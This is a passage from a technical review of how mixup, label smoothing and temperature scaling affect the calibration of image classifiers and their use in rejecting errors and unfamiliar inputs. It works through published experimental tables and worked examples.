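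The fitted temperatures help explain this. They were between 1.8 and 4.2 for the standard networks but between 0.96 and 1.11 for the networks trained with label smoothing. Adjusting overall confidence could therefore do little for the smoothed networks, whose ECE on CIFAR-10 was still 2.5% after scaling. They were still overconfident on their lowest-confidence predictions.

A network can have the right average confidence and still be hard to correct. For example, suppose a network sorts images into two classes, and half the images are easy and half are hard. It gets 95% of the easy images right and 65% of the hard ones.

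| | Confidence on easy / hard images | ECE | Best temperature | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 99.99% / 86.5% | 13.2% | 3 | 0% |
| Network B | 85% / 75% | 10% | 0.9 | 10% |

Network A's logit gaps are exactly three times too large, so dividing its logits by 3 makes it perfectly calibrated. Network B's average confidence of 80% already equals its accuracy, but its confidence is nearly the same on easy and hard images. Raising confidence improves calibration on the easy images but worsens it on the hard ones, and lowering confidence does the reverse.

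Wang, Feng and Zhang argue that regularized training turns networks into something like B. To measure how hard each training image was, they recorded the epoch after which the network always classified it correctly. In standard networks, the top logits covered a wide range and partly separated the images learned early from those learned late. Label smoothing and the logit penalty made that range narrow and the separation much weaker.

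They did not test mixup or the explicit confidence penalty. The penalty could have the same effect, because when it balances the classification loss, every correctly classified training example has the same confidence, however hard it was to learn.

Their comparison favors standard training in one respect. They chose each method's strength by its ECE on the test images before temperature scaling, then kept that strength when they added scaling. The strength that gives the lowest ECE without scaling may not give the lowest ECE with it. On CIFAR-100, for example, focal loss at the chosen strength cut accuracy from 64.6% to 60.4%. Mukhoti and colleagues, who used a different focal loss schedule and a larger network, had found that focal loss did better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 even after scaling.

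The same study tried the reverse of focal loss, giving more weight to examples on which the network is already confident. This made networks more overconfident, but after temperature scaling they had a lower ECE on both CIFAR datasets than networks trained with cross-entropy.

### Mixup before and after scaling

Two years later, Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on mixup. They trained ResNets with 18, 50, 110 and 152 layers on four image datasets, with α at 0.1, 0.5 and 1, which gave 48 comparisons with standard training. Each result is the average of three runs. They fitted the temperatures on 5,000 held-out images, or 10,000 for Tiny-ImageNet.

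Here are the results for ResNet-18, again as ECE in percent before and after scaling:

| | Standard training | Mixup, α = 0.1 | Mixup, α = 0.5 | Mixup, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.15 → 0.50 | 3.96 → 0.99 | 11.2 → 1.23 | 14.8 → 1.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.33 → 0.65 | 2.57 → 1.04 | 6.87 → 1.15 | 12.1 → 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.9 → 2.56 | 2.43 → 1.76 | 10.8 → 1.22 | 13.0 → 1.25 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 23.2 → 1.33 | 8.57 → 1.32 | 3.98 → 1.33 | 6.85 → 1.49 |

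Across all four ResNets, mixup had the lower ECE in 29 of the 48 comparisons (about 60%) before scaling. After scaling, its ECE was lower in 7, tied in 2 and higher in 39. The paper reports that mixup did worse in nearly 82% of comparisons, but that figure also includes a second version of the test, in which the researchers chose the temperature directly on the test images. Mixup did no better in that version, so a poor choice of held-out images cannot explain the result.

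CIFAR-100 is the main exception. With α = 0.1, all four mixup networks still had lower ECE than standard training after scaling, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. With stronger mixing, only ResNet-18 kept that advantage. For ResNet-152 with α = 1, ECE after scaling was 3.5% with mixup and 2.4% with standard training.

After temperature scaling, the gap was under half a point in 30 of the 39 comparisons that mixup lost, and over a full point in only one. Scaling itself had a much larger effect. It removed over 11 points of ECE from the CIFAR-10 network trained with α = 1, which then trailed the standard network by 0.3 points. Someone who has already trained a network with strong mixup can therefore recover most of the lost calibration without retraining.

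In the appendix to the 2023 paper, mixup also did worse than standard training in 15 of 18 comparisons with histogram binning, so the problem is not specific to temperature scaling. The pattern was weaker in the appendix's DenseNet-121 results, where the CIFAR-10 networks with α = 0.5 and α = 1 had a slightly lower ECE after scaling than the standard network.

The appendix also reports cross-entropy after scaling, which is more favorable to mixup. With α = 1, mixup had the lower cross-entropy in all eight comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.97 to 0.90. Better predictions also lower cross-entropy, and accuracy in that case rose from 74.4% to 77.2%. On SVHN, where mixup with α = 1 did not improve accuracy, cross-entropy was higher with mixup in all four comparisons. It was also clearly higher for the two largest networks on Tiny-ImageNet, where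 accuracy fell.

So even with temperature scaling, mixup can be worth using for better predictions if it raises accuracy on the task. It is much harder to justify for calibration alone.

### Tracing the harm to softened labels

As the earlier decomposition showed, mixup shrinks images and labels towards their averages and adds noise. To find out which part makes networks harder to rescale, Wang and colleagues trained four partial versions:

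- **Shrunken images and labels.** This keeps the shrinkage and leaves out the noise.
- **Mixed labels only.** The image stays as it was, but its label is blended with that of a random partner.
- **Mixed images within a class.** Both images have the same label, so the blend keeps it in one-hot form.
- **Mixed images only.** The images can come from different classes, but the blend gets the one-hot label of just one of them.

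The table shows how much each version changed ECE after scaling, compared with standard training. Changes in accuracy are in brackets. All figures are percentage points averaged over the four ResNets, and the Tiny-ImageNet averages also include two pretrained networks.

| | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup, α = 1 | +0.36 (−0.4) | +0.13 (+1.5) | +0.10 (+3.6) | +0.51 (−0.9) |
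| Shrunken images and labels | +0.55 (−0.3) | +0.91 (−1.0) | +2.24 (−3.9) | +1.26 (−11.5) |
| Mixed labels only | +0.55 (−0.1) | +0.78 (−0.2) | +1.56 (+1.5) | +1.14 (−0.6) |
| Mixed images within a class | −0.21 (−0.8) | −0.11 (+0.1) | −0.69 (−1.1) | +0.13 (−3.7) |
| Mixed images only | −0.16 (−1.1) | −0.21 (+0.6) | −0.53 (+0.2) | +0.27 (−3.0) |

Compared with standard training, both versions with softened labels made ECE worse on every dataset. Both versions with one-hot labels improved it on three of the four datasets and made it slightly worse on Tiny-ImageNet. This is good evidence that the softened labels cause most of the harm.

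Full mixup did less damage than softened labels alone. One plausible reason is that its labels match its images. When only the labels are mixed, the image doesn't show which other class was mixed into its label, so the network can do no better than predict the average softened label, as in label smoothing. A blended image does contain that information, so the network can learn to be less confident only when the image is ambiguous.

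The 2019 study also blended images while keeping hard labels, and found that this loses mixup's calibration benefit. The two results are compatible because the 2019 networks had no temperature scaling. Hard labels leave a network overconfident, but a single temperature can largely correct this.

Neither one-hot version is a good substitute for mixup, since both give up most or all of its gain in accuracy.

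### Recovering the original outputs

Wang and colleagues designed mixup inference in training to train on blended images without softened labels. The method blends the same two images twice with different weights, then works out what the network would have produced for each original.

Suppose image a is a cat and image b is a dog, and the two weights are 0.8 and 0.3. The blends are

- first blend: 0.8a + 0.2b
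- second blend: 0.3a + 0.7b

Mixup rests on the idea that blending inputs should blend outputs in the same proportions. If that holds for the logits, and A and B are the unknown logits for the two original images, then

out₁ = 0.8A + 0.2B
out₂ = 0.3A + 0.7B

These are two equations with two unknowns, and solving them gives

A = 1.4·out₁ − 0.4·out₂
B = 1.6·out₂ − 0.6·out₁

Suppose the cat logit minus the dog logit is 4 for the first blend and −1 for the second. The recovered difference is 1.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 6 for the cat picture, and −1.6 × 1 − 0.6 × 4 = −4 for the dog picture. Blending 6 and −4 with the original weights gives back 4 and −1. (The formula printed in the paper for the second image has the two outputs in the wrong places, so it doesn't give −4 here.)

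The network then applies softmax to A and B separately. The loss is the cross-entropy of A against the one-hot label "cat" plus that of B against "dog". The network still trains only on blended images, but no label splits its probability between classes.

For any two weights λ₁ and λ₂, the general solution is

A = [(1 − λ₂)·out₁ − (1 − λ₁)·out₂] / (λ₁ − λ₂)
B = [λ₁·out₂ − λ₂·out₁] / (λ₁ − λ₂)

Real networks are not exactly linear, so each output contains some error, and dividing by λ₁ − λ₂ magnifies it. With weights of 0.8 and 0.3, independent errors of equal size in the two outputs become about 1.5 times as large in A. With 0.6 and 0.5, the formula is A = 5·out₁ − 4·out₂, and the error becomes 6.4 times as large. The researchers therefore draw one weight above 0.5 and the other below it, and in some versions also require them to be more than 0.5 apart.

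The unmixing can take place only at the final logits, or after every block of layers as well, with new weights for each round of mixing. The table uses the same format as the previous one, with α = 1:

| | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final logits only, weights over 0.5 apart | −0.19 (−1.6) | −0.17 (+1.1) | −0.24 (+2.2) | +0.21 (−0.4) |
| Every block | −0.24 (+0.1) | −0.15 (+1.3) | −0.74 (+3.1) | 0.00 (+0.8) |
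| Every block, weights over 0.5 apart | −0.11 (+0.4) | −0.04 (+1.4) | −0.53 (+3.4) | −0.08 (+1.8) |

The version in the last row improved both measures on all four datasets. Its ECE gains over standard training are tiny except on CIFAR-100, so its main benefit is keeping mixup's accuracy without making the network harder to rescale. It also lowered average cross-entropy after scaling on every dataset.

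Wang and colleagues first tried unmixing only at prediction time, on networks trained with ordinary mixup. They blended each test image with 15 random partners and averaged the recovered logits. For ResNet-152 on CIFAR-100, this reduced ECE after temperature scaling from 3.5% to 1.7%. But this method takes up to 30 passes through the network for one prediction, and a deep ensemble with the same compute budget did about as well or better.

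### When temperature scaling fails

The case against mixup depends on temperature scaling working well on standard networks. Chidambaram and Ge's theorem on overlapping classes shows that temperature scaling can fail, and an extreme case shows how large the remaining calibration error can be.

Suppose every input could belong to either of two classes with equal probability, out of K in total, and the network picks one of the two and treats all the other classes alike. The best temperature lowers the top class to 50% but spreads the rest evenly over K − 1 classes. The cross-entropy is then too high by

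½ ln(K − 1)

This is 1.1 for 10 classes, 2.3 for 100 and 3.5 for 1,000. ECE would not detect the problem, because the network gives its top class 50% confidence and is right half the time. The theorem concerns the full set of probabilities, whereas most experiments in this field measure only the top one.

Chidambaram and Ge also tested ResNeXt-50 on real images. To create overlap, they paired each class with another and changed a share of its training labels to the partner's. The table shows ECE in percent, averaged over five runs:

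| | Standard | Standard, scaled | Mixup | Mixup, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no changed labels | 23.2 | 22.6 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% changed | 56.4 | 55.4 | 17.6 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-100, no changed labels | 45.5 | 43.7 | 8.1 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% changed | 61.0 | 58.5 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| SVHN, no changed labels | 7.1 | 7.0 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| SVHN, 50% changed | 48.8 | 48.0 | 13.1 | 12.0 |

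Mixup has a much lower ECE in every case except SVHN with its original labels. Temperature scaling hardly helps the standard networks, even on unaltered CIFAR-10, where it reduced ECE by four-fifths in the 2023 study. Chidambaram and Ge attribute this to their training setup. They used no data augmentation or weight decay and trained until the networks made no errors on the training set, as their theory assumes.

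That explains why the standard networks were so overconfident, but probably not why scaling failed. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, the standard network's cross-entropy after scaling was 5.50. A very high temperature makes all 100 classes equally likely, which gives 4.61, so a properly fitted temperature should have done at least that well. Scaling also cut cross-entropy by about 9% in every one of their nine settings. When confident mistakes dominate the loss, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/T, where T is the temperature, so a consistent 9% cut suggests a temperature near 1.1 each time, however overconfident the network was. The search for the best temperature probably stopped too soon, as it seems to have done in their experiment with Gaussian clouds.

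The theorem therefore shows a limit of temperature scaling, but the image experiments are weak evidence that mixup works better than a well-fitted temperature. The experiments do show that mixup greatly reduces overconfidence in networks trained with no other regularization.

### Retraining the classifier on unmixed images

Another way to avoid softened labels is to use mixup for only part of the training. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) proposes a two-stage method called MaC-Cal. The first stage trains the whole network, optionally with mixup. The second stage replaces the final classifier with a new two-layer one, freezes the rest of the network, and trains the new classifier for 40 epochs on unmixed images. During this training, MaC-Cal randomly switches off some of the classifier's weights and adjusts how many according to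 the gap between confidence and accuracy.

The table gives ECE without temperature scaling, with accuracy in brackets, in percent. The CIFAR figures are averages over four networks.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 2.4 (96.1) | 4.9 (80.8) | 7.5 (60.1) |
| Mixup, then the second stage | 1.1 (96.0) | 3.3 (80.8) | 0.6 (61.5) |
| Mixup inference in training | 2.8 (96.2) | 8.1 (78.7) | 1.9 (61.7) |
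| Mixup inference in training, then the second stage | 0.9 (96.3) | 2.8 (78.4) | 0.8 (61.9) |

The second stage lowered ECE in every case and barely changed accuracy on CIFAR. The large gain for mixup on Tiny-ImageNet is less certain. It assumes that plain mixup has an ECE of 7.5% on that dataset, but another table in the paper lists 3.3%. All the results come from a single random seed.

Without temperature scaling, mixup inference in training looks worse than plain mixup on both CIFAR datasets here. This is expected, because it trains on one-hot labels and relies on scaling to remove the resulting overconfidence. A ranking by unscaled ECE therefore doesn't evaluate the method as it is meant to be used. The paper's tables also don't show whether MaC-Cal's second stage does better than fitting a temperature to the mixup network.

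In the paper's comparison, mixup inference in training took 77% to 91% longer than standard training because every pair of images goes through the network in two different blends. MaC-Cal's second stage added about 5%.

### Corrections with more parameters

The studies above that rescaled their networks all relied mainly on a single temperature, but stronger corrections now exist. In *CalArena*, a benchmark by Berta and colleagues, structured matrix scaling came first on most multiclass image tasks. This method multiplies the vector of logits by a matrix, so the logit of one class can affect the probability of another, and it penalizes the matrix entries to limit overfitting. On average across these tasks, it beat about 95% of the competing methods, while leaving the network uncorrected beat fewer than 20%.

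The penalty is essential. Without it, matrix scaling has the same number of parameters, K(K + 1) for K classes, but did little better than a single temperature.

In principle, a matrix could also help with overlapping classes. If a classifier often confuses cats and dogs, a matrix can let a high cat logit raise the probability of "dog" without raising that of "truck", which no temperature can do. But *CalArena* compares corrections rather than training methods, so it does not test whether a matrix would change the ranking of mixup and standard training.

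A lower Brier score after temperature scaling would show which network gives the more useful probabilities, but not whether that network is also better calibrated. For a fixed network, a correction can lower the Brier score only by improving calibration. But two networks trained in different ways can also differ in how well their outputs separate the classes, which also affects the score.

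## Using confidence to reject errors and unfamiliar inputs

People often use a classifier's confidence to decide which predictions to trust. A hospital might accept a network's reading of a scan when its confidence is high and send the other scans to a doctor. This works well if wrong predictions have lower confidence than right ones, even if the confidence values are too high or too low, so a training method can improve calibration and still make errors harder to pick out.

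### Selective classification

A selective classifier accepts a prediction if its confidence is above a threshold and rejects it otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs the classifier accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage, and the area under it is the average risk over all levels of coverage.

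AUROC measures only how confidence ranks predictions. For error detection, it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error, with ties counting as half.

Suppose two models each classify 90 of 100 images correctly:

- **Model A** gives 99% confidence to 80 images and gets them all right. It gives 85% confidence to the other 20 and gets 10 right.
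- **Model B** gives 94% confidence to 50 images and gets 47 right. It gives 86% confidence to the other 50 and gets 43 right.

| | ECE | AUROC | Risk at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7.8% | 94.4% | 0% |
| Model B | 0% | 61.1% | 9% |

Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is of little use for identifying which predictions are wrong. Model A is overconfident, yet all its errors are among the 20 images with lower confidence, so rejecting those 20 removes every error.

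Temperature scaling can change how predictions rank by confidence, but only when there are more than two classes. With two, a larger gap between the logits always means higher confidence, whatever the temperature. Suppose one prediction splits its probability 62/19/19 over three classes and another splits it 60/40/0. At T = 2, their confidences become 47.5% and 55.1%, so they swap places.

### Mixup and the ranking of errors

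Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested whether popular calibration methods help with rejecting errors. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs of each. With a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, mixup reduced ECE from 4.1% to 3.0% and focal loss reduced it to 1.6%. The ranking of errors did not improve:

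| ResNet-110 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Average risk, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Average risk, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90.8% | 0.99% | 85.0% | 9.4% |
| Mixup | 86.9% | 1.51% | 84.0% | 9.5% |
| Label smoothing | 81.9% | 2.45% | 82.9% | 11.1% |
| Focal loss | 90.7% | 1.07% | 84.2% | 9.7% |

Mixup also lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 by about 2 points with each of the other three networks. The evidence against mixup is weak on CIFAR-100, where its average risk was lower than that of standard training with three of the four networks because it made fewer errors overall.

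Mixup did better on one measure even on CIFAR-10. If the confidence threshold is set so that 95% of correct predictions pass, 45.0% of the standard ResNet's errors also pass, compared with 41.2% of the mixup network's. The difference is not much larger than the variation between runs, but mixup did better with all four networks.

The follow-up by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, repeated the comparison with a slightly different training schedule. These are the CIFAR-10 results, as AUROC with accuracy in brackets, both in percent:

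| | ResNet-110 | Wide ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90.1 (94.3) | 93.1 (95.9) | 93.1 (94.8) |
| Mixup | 86.2 (94.7) | 90.8 (96.7) | 89.9 (94.9) |
| Label smoothing | 81.4 (93.9) | 83.6 (95.9) | 82.8 (94.6) |
| Focal loss | 90.7 (93.9) | 92.2 (96.0) | 92.7 (94.3) |

Based on their accuracies, the standard ResNet-110 misclassifies about 570 of the 10,000 test images and the mixup network about 531. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, both networks accept about 92% of all images. The standard network accepts 247 misclassified images, for a risk of 2.7%, and the mixup network accepts 216, for a risk of 2.3%.

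Yet the average risk over all levels of coverage is 0.95% with standard training and 1.63% with mixup. Since mixup has the lower risk at 92% and 100% coverage, it must have a higher risk than standard training at lower coverage, which means that some of its errors are among its most confident predictions. Mixup is therefore a reasonable choice for a system that rejects only its few most doubtful predictions, but a poor one for a system that accepts only its most confident predictions.

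Comparing networks by AUROC slightly disadvantages the more accurate one, because if mixup corrects the errors that were easiest to spot, the remaining ones are harder to spot on average. This effect cannot explain much of the result for ResNet-110. Removing the 39 errors that are easiest to spot from the standard network's 570 would lower its AUROC by at most about 0.7 points, while the actual difference is 3.9 points. For the Wide ResNet, where mixup removed about a fifth of the errors, this effect could account for most of the drop.

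Both studies also found worse rankings on ImageNet. Temperature scaling had little effect. On the two CIFAR datasets, fitting the temperature on held-out images lowered AUROC by 0.2 to 1.8 points, while fitting it on the test images raised AUROC by at most 0.2 points.

### Why label smoothing spoils the ranking

The same gradient calculation that shows how label smoothing lowers confidence also shows where it lowers it most. Suppose the predicted class is correct with true probability q. Averaged over possible labels, cross-entropy gives the top logit a gradient of p − q. Label smoothing replaces q with (1 − ε)q + ε/K, which adds

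ε(q − 1/K)

to the gradient. A positive gradient pushes the logit down, so Xia and colleagues call this added part the suppression gradient.

With ten classes and ε = 0.1, suppose the predictions for two images both have 90% confidence, but the first has a 95% chance of being correct and the second only 40%. The added push is 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.1) = 0.085 for the first and 0.1 × (0.40 − 0.1) = 0.03 for the second, so label smoothing holds down the more reliable prediction almost three times as hard.

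Xia and colleagues accept that the ranking would survive if the network learned the smoothed probabilities exactly, because a higher q would still mean higher confidence. Their explanation depends on the network fitting some inputs better than others, so that predictions with the same confidence have different chances of being right. They found signs of this effect in a ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing, where errors had larger top logits than correct predictions with the same confidence. With standard training, the two groups had similar logits.

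On ImageNet, none of the label-smoothed networks tested could reach a 1% error rate on the images they accepted without rejecting nearly every image. This held for both ResNet-50 and a small Vision Transformer, and stronger smoothing made confidence worse at ranking correct predictions above errors. When no images were rejected, the smoothed networks were slightly more accurate, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have preferred them.

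The same pattern appeared in a network that labels each pixel of a street photograph. The version trained with label smoothing misclassified part of a sidewalk as road with high confidence, while the standard version made the same mistake with much lower confidence.

Xia and colleagues then mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes. They expected the networks to fit the sketches less well, having trained only on photographs. The table shows what ResNet-50 accepts when it keeps only the most confident 10% of the combined set:

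| | Photographs accepted (errors) | Sketches accepted (errors) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 7,940 (94) | 1,148 (74) | 1.8% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 7,422 (174) | 1,666 (296) | 5.2% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.2 | 6,808 (225) | 2,280 (549) | 8.5% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.3 | 6,726 (258) | 2,362 (647) | 10.0% |

Most of the extra errors come from the sketches, as the explanation predicts. The Vision Transformer's risk also rose, but by less, from 1.4% to 6.0%.

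### Repairing the ranking with logit normalization

If errors have larger top logits than correct predictions at the same confidence, then the size of the logits contains information that softmax throws away. Logit normalization, a method from earlier work by Cattelan and Silva, uses it. It first subtracts the average logit from all the logits, then replaces confidence with

z_top / (Σ |zₖ|^m)^(1/m)

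where m is a whole number from 1 to 8, chosen on held-out data for the lowest average risk.

In a ten-class example, one image has logits of 6 and 4 for its top two classes, another has 10 and 8, and all other logits are zero. Softmax gives them confidences of 86.6% and 88.1%, ranking the second image higher. With m = 5, the normalized scores are 0.985 and 0.956, which reverses the order. The method treats large logits as a reason for less confidence, which suits a label-smoothed network.

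Logit normalization brought the label-smoothed networks close to the standard ones while keeping their accuracy. It barely helped the standard networks, whose top logits carried no such extra information. It also left some confident mistakes, including a large misclassified area in one street scene. The normalized score is not a probability, so it doesn't replace calibration. A system could use the normalized score to reject predictions and a fitted temperature to report confidence for the rest.

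The repair matters for anyone who downloads a pretrained network, because the public training recipes for EfficientNet, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt include label smoothing. Many ImageNet recipes combine it with mixup.

### Does the explanation extend to mixup and the penalty?

Xia and colleagues left mixup out of their experiments because it also changes the labels, and they call it an important subject for future work. A similar calculation suggests that mixup could have the same fault as label smoothing. For a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog, we can compare mixup's label with a one-hot "cat" label. If the network predicts "cat", mixup adds 0.3 to the gradient on the top logit, which holds the logit down. If the network predicts "dog", mixup adds −0.3, which pushes the top logit up. If it predicts "truck", nothing changes. Like label smoothing, mixup therefore holds down the top logit only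 when the prediction matches the main label.

Mixup is only partly comparable to label smoothing because its labels match what is in the image, so the network can stay confident about an ordinary image of a cat. That may be why mixup lowered the ResNet-110's AUROC on CIFAR-10 by about 4 points, compared with 9 for label smoothing. The gap could also come from differences in how strongly the two methods were applied. To test this directly, one could vary mixup's α, check whether errors have larger top logits than correct predictions at the same confidence, and try logit normalization on the mixup networks.

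The confidence penalty has the same gradient for a right and a wrong prediction with identical probabilities, so this argument does not apply to it. The penalty could still worsen the ranking, however. Zhu and colleagues tested a penalty on the absolute size of the logits, which also ignores the label, and it lowered AUROC for ResNet-110 from 90.8% to 87.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.0% to 82.7% on CIFAR-100. The imbalance that Xia's team identified therefore cannot be the only thing that worsens a ranking.

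Zhu's team gives the broader explanation that these methods lower confidence on all examples and erase the differences in confidence between easy and hard ones. That could apply to a strong entropy penalty too, but neither Zhu's team nor Xia's tested it.

Zhu and colleagues also point out that mixup and label smoothing worsen ECE on the correctly classified images alone. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because accuracy within that group is 100% by definition. Any method that lowers confidence there must raise the group's ECE, even if it lowers confidence on the errors by more. Rejecting errors depends on how much the confidence scores of right and wrong predictions overlap, which AUROC measures directly.

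### Better calibration and better ranking together

Calibration and ranking don't have to conflict. Zhu and colleagues noticed that AUROC can peak and then fall late in training while test accuracy is still rising. They tried to fix this with methods that find "flat" solutions, where small changes to the network's weights hardly affect the loss. They reasoned that a correct prediction with a wide margin over the other classes should stay correct after such changes.

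They combined two existing methods. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights from several points in training. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for the small change in the weights that would increase the loss most, and trains the network to have a low loss even after that change. For ResNet-110, the combination gave these results:

| | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | ECE, CIFAR-100 |
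|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90.8% | 4.1% | 85.0% | 15.7% |
| SWA + SAM | 93.8% | 0.5% | 87.2% | 3.4% |

It also improved the ranking with the other three networks. But flat solutions don't always prevent soft labels from harming the ranking. Xia's team trained all its Vision Transformers with SAM, and label smoothing still made their rankings worse.

### Images from unknown classes

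A deployed classifier will also receive inputs that belong to none of its classes, which researchers call out-of-distribution. It must still assign each of these inputs to a class, so its prediction is always wrong, but ideally its confidence will be low.

Thulasidasan and colleagues tested this in their 2019 study. They trained VGG-16 on the ten classes of STL-10 and then gave it ImageNet photographs from other classes, as well as random noise with the same average brightness and variance as the training images. AUROC here is the chance that a familiar image gets higher confidence than an unfamiliar one:

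| | Unseen ImageNet classes | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.6% | 73.3% |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 | 83.3% | 95.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 56.2% | 54.2% |
| Dropout at prediction time, 10 passes | 78.9% | 70.6% |

Mixup's advantage is small on photographs but large on noise. The researchers also added increasing amounts of noise to the test images. As the images grew less like its training data, the standard network's confidence fell and then rose again, so a confidence threshold would accept some inputs that were almost pure noise. The mixup network's confidence fell gradually along with its accuracy. At the strongest noise level, its accuracy was still about 25%, while the standard network's was 10%, which is chance level.

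The result for temperature scaling is hard to believe. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Thulasidasan and colleagues attribute the result to scaling lowering confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images alike, but lowering all the scores does not in itself change their order. A temperature can reorder predictions only through the probabilities of the other classes, as in the three-class example above.

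Even an extreme temperature should leave a usable ranking. For very large T, the top probability is approximately

(1/K) · (1 + (z_top − z̄)/T)

where z̄ is the average logit. The ranking then depends on how far the top logit is above the average, which is still informative. In their 2024 experiments, Zhu and colleagues ranked predictions by a very similar score, the top logit itself. For detecting errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it was about 3 to 7 points of AUROC worse than confidence. A fall of 24 points, almost to chance, therefore suggests a fault in the fitting or scoring, or some other difference between the two networks. The test used one architecture and one small training set, so it is weak evidence that temperature scaling harms the detection of unfamiliar images.

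Mixup's success may not be typical either. In 2022, Francesco Pinto and colleagues reported that mixup often made unfamiliar images harder to detect, because the network also became less certain about familiar ones. Their alternative, RegMixup, adds the mixup loss to the ordinary cross-entropy loss on unmixed images. The cross-entropy term keeps the network confident on real photographs, while the mixup term limits its confidence on blends. They found that this improved accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Their explanation of why mixup hurts detection fits the other evidence that a large α often makes networks underconfident on familiar images.

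### Two different reasons to reject an input

A single confidence threshold cannot be ideal for catching both errors and unfamiliar inputs. Zhu and colleagues show this by comparing the best possible rule for each. The rule for errors rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a cut-off, which is 90% if a rejection is a tenth as bad as a mistake. The rule for unfamiliar inputs rejects an input when it is too rare among familiar inputs compared with unfamiliar ones.

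Suppose two equally common classes have measurements centered on −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. A measurement of 0 is common but could belong to either class, so the first rule rejects it. A measurement of 5 is four standard deviations from the nearer center, so a familiar input would almost never produce it. But if it did come from one of the two classes, there would be a 99.995% chance that it came from the one centered on 1, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier would accept it with near certainty.

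Mixup's blends always lie between training examples, so they train the network to be unsure there but don't directly train it on inputs outside that range. Any benefit on those inputs depends on how the network extrapolates.

Methods built to detect unfamiliar inputs can likewise make errors harder to catch. One of the best known, outlier exposure, trains the network to assign equal probability to every class on a separate set of unrelated images. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that it lowered the AUROC for detecting errors in all three networks tested. For a DenseNet, AUROC fell from 93.1% to 91.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.2% to 84.3% on CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure reduced confidence on correctly classified images, much as label smoothing does.

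Their alternative uses mixup to bring the unrelated images closer to the mistakes a classifier makes. It adds a "reject" output class and blends each training image with an unrelated one. A blend of 70% cat and 30% unrelated image gets the label 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "reject". The network also trains on ordinary images with one-hot labels, so training doesn't push it to be unsure about a clear photograph of a cat. Adding the reject class without blending helped little. Zhu and colleagues report that blending significantly improved error detection and gave strong detection of unfamiliar images, without a loss of accuracy.

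### Corrupted images

Blur, noise and bad weather pose a different problem, because the image still belongs to a known class and the network may classify it correctly. The usual test sets, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, contain the CIFAR test images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of intensity. Networks tend to become more overconfident as the corruption gets stronger, because their accuracy falls faster than their confidence.

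This helps explain why mixup, which had made the ensembles of Wen and colleagues underconfident on clean images, improved both their calibration and their accuracy on corrupted ones. The right α therefore depends on the images the system will receive. If α is tuned on clean images, the network may be overconfident in fog, while tuning it for fog may lead the system to reject correct predictions in clear weather.

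Wen designed confidence-adjusted mixup (CAMixup) to avoid this trade-off by mixing only the classes on which the model is overconfident. Its best reported results on CIFAR-10 were an ECE of 0.4% and an accuracy of 97.5% on clean images, and an ECE of 2.3% and an accuracy of 89.8% on corrupted ones.

Good calibration on corrupted images doesn't guarantee that a system can identify its errors. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, corruption lowered the standard ResNet-110's AUROC for detecting errors from 90.8% to 79.5%. Combining SWA and SAM gave 84.7% on the corrupted images. Zhu and colleagues did not report how well mixup's confidence separated errors from correct predictions on these images.

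### Deciding when to stop computing

Confidence can also control how much computation a network uses. The network in *ADC-RANet* has eight exits, each with its own classifier, and starts with a low-resolution version of the image. When it rejects a prediction, it passes the image to a later exit, which takes more computation.

The paper compares networks trained on CIFAR-100 with and without mixup (α = 2), using a threshold of 80%. The table gives the percentage of images that stopped at each exit and, in brackets, the percentage of those classified correctly. The totals and the combined row are calculated from the paper's figures for single exits.

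| | Standard training | Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Exit 1 | 58.0 (87.7) | 41.3 (95.1) |
| Exit 2 | 17.1 (65.6) | 12.9 (85.7) |
| Exits 3 to 7 | 19.6 (52.2) | 20.9 (74.8) |
| Exit 8 | 5.3 (26.7) | 24.8 (42.2) |
| All images | 100 (73.7) | 100 (76.5) |

With standard training, more than half the images stopped at the first exit, and about one in eight of those predictions was wrong. Mixup reduced the number of images that stopped there and cut the exit's error rate to one in twenty.

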